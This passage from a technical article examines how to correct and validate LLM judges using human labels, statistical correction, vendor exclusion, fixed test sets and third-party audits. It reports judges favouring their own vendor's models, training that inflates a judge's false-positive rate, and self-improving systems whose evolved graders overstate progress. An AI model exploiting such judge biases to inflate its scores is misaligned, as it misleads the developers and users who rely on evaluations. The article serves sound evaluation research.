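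This check is far better than none, and the published comparison lets readers see how much the model's help may have changed the result. But the third reader examined only the disagreements, so if the model and the person made the same error on any of the other 723 codes, it would have counted as a correct answer.

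## Trials of ways to restore an independent reference

A person recoded 30 papers in the census of self-improving systems, and comparing the two sets of codes exposed errors that nobody could have found from the model's codes alone. Similarly, a developer with 10,000 chatbot answers can have experts label a small random sample and use those labels to correct the model's grades. Other remedies try to make the models' errors less alike, or keep part of the evaluation where training cannot influence it.

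### Correcting many grades with a few labels

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 of the medical chatbot's answers and passes 80% of them. Pharmacists then label 200 of these answers, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's grades. The judge passed 80% of the 200, but the pharmacists pass only 70%. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 70%.

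Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The large set of grades helps when the labelled sample happens to be unusual. If the judge had passed 84% of the 200, those answers would probably have been better than average, and the estimate would be 80 − (84 − 70) = 66%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate and its variance as

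$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{N+n}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j), \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\text{Var}(\tilde s)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(\tilde s-s)}{n}$$

where s is 1 if the experts pass an answer and 0 if they fail it, s̃ is the judge's verdict, n is the number of labelled answers (200) and N is the number that only the judge graded (9,800). The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the pharmacists disagree about individual answers. Both columns of the table fit the pass rates in the example.

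| The 200 labelled answers | Judge errs only by passing | Judge errs both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 140 | 120 |
| Judge passes, pharmacists fail | 20 | 40 |
| Judge fails, pharmacists pass | 0 | 20 |
| Both fail | 40 | 20 |
| Corrected estimate | 70% | 70% |
| 95% interval, human labels alone | 63.6% to 76.4% | 63.6% to 76.4% |
| 95% interval, corrected grades | 65.8% to 74.2% | 62.5% to 77.5% |
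| 95% interval, corrected grades with the best weight | 65.8% to 74.2% | 63.8% to 76.2% |

In the second column, the plain correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++, described briefly in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), avoids this by giving the judge's grades less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. With 10,000 uncorrected grades, the interval would be 79.2% to 80.8%, far narrower than any in the table but well above 70%.

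The correction removes the average effect of any error that the judge shares with the chatbot, whatever its cause, as long as the pharmacists don't make the same error. No analysis of the judges' votes could do this. The correction requires 200 expert labels, and a developer has to collect a new set for each new version of the chatbot. If training raises the judge's pass rate to 88% while true accuracy stays at 70%, subtracting the old 10 points gives 78%, which falsely indicates an 8-point gain.

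The 200 answers must also be a random sample. Most work on the method assumes that evaluators choose what to label without looking at earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking*. A developer who labels only the answers that the judge failed, as in the benchmark repairs described earlier, can't apply this formula. The formula also doesn't help during training, because it corrects the average, not the individual verdicts, and taking 10 points off every grade doesn't change a GRPO update.

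### Agreement is a poor substitute for correction

Researchers often check a judge against some human labels, report good agreement, and then analyse the judge's raw scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this practice and found that it produces too many false discoveries. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias towards one system can be statistically significant. In one demonstration, scores from a real judge in "substantial agreement" with people showed a highly significant difference where none existed.

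Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies the correction automatically and does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is very low, since 15 labels would leave an uncertainty of roughly 15 points either way in the first column of the table. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation is 0.58 for the judge in the first column and 0.05 for the one in the second, although their pass rates are identical.

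A cheaper approach is to correct a known bias, such as a preference for length, without human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that adjusting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries in SummEval, the collection of news summaries. Longer summaries there also received higher human scores, with a correlation of 0.79, so the adjustment removed a useful sign of quality. It helped on a benchmark where people's labels didn't reflect the judge's preference. A developer needs some human labels to know which case applies.

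*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method, which builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate and can allow them to differ between groups of answers. Those rates can go out of date too, because training a model against a judge tends to raise the judge's false-positive rate.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how much human work even the best correction could save. They measured the saving as the number of times more human labels an evaluator would need to get the same precision without a judge. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, that factor is at most

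$$\tau_{\max}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

however many answers the judge grades. Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the truth on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case ρ² can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed 2. At best, the judge turns 200 human labels into the equivalent of 400.

Suppose the chatbot is right on 90% of the questions and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. In the most favourable case, the judge catches every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and the factor is 1.8. If the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, the factor is only about 1.25. The judge in the second column of the earlier table also meets the theorem's condition, since it agrees with the pharmacists on 70% of the answers and the pharmacists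 pass 70%. It makes 200 labels worth about 210. The judge in the first column is right on 90% of the answers, well above the chatbot's 70%, and makes 200 labels worth about 470.

The theorem assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that the labelled ones are a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and ignores the questions' content. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for the standard correction when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. They also tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts choose between chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below 2.

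A factor of 2 is useful when a pharmacist's time is expensive, but developers hope for much more when they replace people with models. The limit is higher where checking is easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues' more general result allows a factor of 4 for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model. A judge that can look up drug interactions in a reliable database might do that well on the ibuprofen question, even if it could not have written a good answer itself.

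### Barring judges from their own vendor's models

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) presents a system for developers who have no human labels. A "teacher" model turns a short task description into questions and a rubric, "students" answer the questions, and "judges" from several vendors score the answers. To prevent self-preference, the system can exclude any judge made by the same vendor as the student.

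In a validation test, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged three students' answers to 191 public science questions with exact answers. Their scores correlated at 0.86 with correctness and ranked the students in the same order as the answer key. But the students got between 83% and 97% of the questions right, and the three judges agreed on every answer. The test shows that capable models can grade fairly easy questions, but not what a panel adds, because any one of the judges would have given the same scores.

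GPT-4o also scored two OpenAI students in that test. When Apartsin and Aperstein removed judges made by the students' own vendors, no ranking changed and no score moved by more than 0.016. There was thus little self-preference to remove, so the trial doesn't show how well excluding these judges would work where the bias is large, as with GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench.

Excluding judges from a student's own vendor also makes scores harder to compare, because different students face different panels. Suppose one of three judges scores every answer 6 points lower than the others do. Students from other vendors lose 2 points on average, while those from the strict judge's vendor lose nothing. Evaluators should therefore adjust for each judge's general severity before comparing students.

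On summaries, the panel's scores correlated at only 0.23 with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference summary, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o alone. Both correlations may be low partly because the automatic measure is a rough standard.

One trial resembles the medical chatbot case. The system wrote 40 questions about drug interactions, and all three judges ranked the students in the same order, but no pharmacist checked the questions or the grades. One question, printed as an example of realistic output, concerns a pregnant woman taking oral contraceptives. The teacher apparently combined "pregnancy" with a suitable pair of drugs, even though the resulting patient made little sense. The exclusion covers only judging, so a teacher can still write questions that suit its own vendor's students.

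### When agreement determines who is trusted

CoEval can also weight judges by how well they agree with the rest of the panel. Apartsin and Aperstein tested this by adding three broken judges to a panel of four. One gave random scores, one gave the same score to everything, and one preferred worse answers. The panel's correlation with the benchmark measures fell from 0.24 to 0.13 with equal weights, but weighting by agreement raised it to 0.23.

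The safeguard failed when five bad judges with the same systematic error faced four good ones. The five agreed with one another, so they received all the weight and reversed the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein argue that judges from different vendors are unlikely to form such a group, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from three companies shared many of their errors, so relying on vendor diversity is risky. Weighting by agreement can also fail with capable judges. If four of them pass an ibuprofen answer that never mentions other medicines and a fifth correctly objects, the weighting reduces the fifth judge's influence.

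Peer grading depends even more on the models under test. *PRD* (2023) had models compare one another's answers and computed their rankings from the verdicts. *PiCO* (2024) added the assumption that a model's ability should be consistent with the score its peers give it, and adjusted the ranking to make them fit. The assumption is reasonable if better models are also better judges, but a group of related models that favor one another's answers could also satisfy it.

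In *PeerRank* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), models write the questions, answer them with live web access and grade one another without reference answers. The study covered 12 commercial models and 420 questions. Caura.ai, the company behind the study, says the rankings agreed with ground truth. That comparison requires questions with known answers, so it can't directly validate the grades on questions without them.

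Using many peer graders dilutes self-preference. If a model gives itself one extra point and the other 11 graders are fair, its average rises by only 0.08. If three other graders from its family also give it an extra point, its average rises by 0.33. But adding more models of the same kind won't help if all 12 miss the same dangerous omission.

### Changing what the judge sees and how it scores

Hiding the author's name takes almost no effort. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model ranks a shuffled set of anonymous answers that includes its own. This removes the effect of the authorship labels that Chae and colleagues tested, but it leaves the writing style intact. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style removes only part of the preference leakage, takes an extra model call and could introduce errors. Neither measure can correct a model's factual errors, such as one about ibuprofen.

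Yang and colleagues had the judge compare answers on separate qualities instead of choosing which was better overall. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average and required only a new prompt. They explain the effect by analogy with people, who rely more on intuition when a decision overloads their working memory, but this may not be why it works for models.

About two-thirds of the bias remained. If LongCat-Flash-Chat's original bias of 0.307 fell by the average amount, it would still be about 0.21. Part of the reduction could also come from judges choosing less consistently. Yang and colleagues' test of basic competence could help rule this out. To pass, a judge must pick the better of two answers with 80% accuracy when their scores differ by at least 2.5 points out of 10. Running the test again with the new prompt would show whether the judge had become worse at telling good answers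 from bad.

### References that stay fixed

The measures so far still rely on models to give the verdict. An executable test removes that reliance, but it can still be wrong, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. A sealed test set, which nobody uses during development, prevents developers from choosing versions by their scores on its questions. It loses that protection once developers use its results to choose the next version. Chen and colleagues note that studies of ImageNet and Kaggle found less damage from such reuse than worst-case theory predicts, so a test that developers have seen a few times may still be useful.

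Where the reference labels come from matters as much as keeping them fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which argues for rule-based checks on self-improving agents, used 54 examples of code quality as a reference. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Every agent and judge in the study came from the same model family. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model.

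A system that changes its own evaluator can require each new evaluator to pass a test on labels that never change. The Red Queen Gödel Machine did this, yet its advantage disappeared when Chen and colleagues removed the evolved grader from the final panel. A fixed set of labels can show that a new evaluator is accurate on the answers in that set, but it provides little evidence about answers the system learns to write later, where the evaluator is most likely to fail. Experts therefore need to add recent answers to the set from time to time, and developers need to retest the old evaluator on them to keep the comparison fair.

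### A promotion rule for a test used many times

Sun and colleagues' REUSE procedure guards against luck when a system reuses one test set. It compares the old and new versions on the tasks where only one succeeds. If the new version is no better, it should win at most about half of these. Suppose the versions differ on 200 of 2,000 tasks. The new version would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level if it won 113 of the 200. With eight candidates in the first round and an overall error allowance of 5%, REUSE requires 123 wins because it spreads that allowance across all the candidates and rounds.

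Sun and colleagues tried the procedure on software that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. A Qwen model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran the experiment 30 times with 2,000 test examples and 30 times with 10,000, and used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under the competing rules were not real improvements, compared with none under REUSE. Although REUSE is stricter, its final systems performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitors.

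This is good evidence that the rule prevents a system from treating chance gains as progress, at least on this task. The land types were known and no model judged the predictions, so the trial did not address shared errors. The system also received detailed feedback from another 20,000 labelled examples, which few developers of medical chatbots would have.

The method is much more expensive for open-ended work because a pharmacist has to read a chatbot's answers again whenever they change, whereas one answer key can be used to grade any number of new predictions. Testing eight candidates on 2,000 questions in each of 200 rounds would require 3.2 million readings. A developer could afford human grades for a few major versions, but would have to rely on models to grade the versions in between.

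### What a third-party evaluator adds

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to report a flattering score and can keep its questions secret. This removes the influence of the developer's choices during training, one of the two conditions for an independent audit. Using a separate organisation doesn't guarantee the other condition, which concerns errors. If the evaluator uses the judge from training with the same prompt, the audit repeats the whole rise in that judge's bias (λ = 1), and a judge from another vendor may still share part of it.

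A developer that audits its own model with pharmacists' labels could have a more independent grader than an outside firm that uses a model judge. But the developer could also decide which results to publish. The best arrangement is for an outside evaluator to choose the questions and have experts label a random sample of the answers, without telling them which model wrote each answer or how the model judge graded it.

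### What guidance asks evaluators to report

In October 2026, Google published advice on checking model judges. Its three main recommendations, as reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, are to test whether a judge repeatedly gives the same answer the same score, measure its agreement with human experts after allowing for chance, and compare at least two different models. Google also suggests using separate judges for separate criteria, so that neat formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy. This resembles Yang and colleagues' method.

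The allowance for chance matters because a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time if 95% of the answers are right, yet its Cohen's κ is zero. The other two checks are weaker because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time, and two models can both make it. According to Lagonsin, Google says that comparing models can reveal deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review, but this works only if the models begin to disagree. Even a good κ doesn't correct the score, so evaluators should also publish the estimate based on the human labels, with its interval.

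Arawjo reports that proposed guidelines from the US standards institute NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals and "error mitigation" for model judges, but complains that such calls are often made without specifying which methods to use. Chen and colleagues give more specific recommendations for self-improving systems. They say developers who claim a better final system should test it on unused tasks with an independent grader, and give the old and new versions the same evaluation budget. If developers claim that the improvement process works reliably, they should run it at least twice from the start and audit each result.

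### When experts disagree or can't check the answer

All these recommendations are harder to follow when there is no agreed answer. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that executives face, concludes that people are the best graders for such open-ended tasks, but acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding new models later is also hard because the original experts may no longer be available.

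Prediction-powered inference still works if its target is the share of answers that a typical expert would pass. A result of 70% could then mean that all experts pass the same 70% of answers, or that 70% of experts pass each answer. Giving some answers to two randomly chosen experts would distinguish these cases, since the pairs would always agree in the first case and 58% of the time in the second.

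The choice of experts also adds uncertainty that the usual interval leaves out. Suppose three pharmacists share the labelling of the 200 answers, and pass rates for the same answers vary between pharmacists with a standard deviation of 8 points. The uncertainty in the first column of the table grows from about 4 points either way to about 10. Recruiting more pharmacists would reduce it, but having the same three label thousands more answers would hardly help.

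Experts may also be wrong more often than the model they are grading. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can reverse a ranking when every question has two possible answers. Suppose the experts are right on 90% of the questions, and two models get all of those right, plus some of the rest. A model with 95% accuracy agrees with the experts on 95% of the questions, because it gives the same wrong answer as they do on 5%. A model with 99% accuracy shares their wrong answer on only 1% and agrees with them on 91%, so it ranks below the weaker model. Correcting a judge with the experts' labels would reproduce this order. Finding the experts' mistakes would take evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as whether patients who followed the advice later suffered bleeding.
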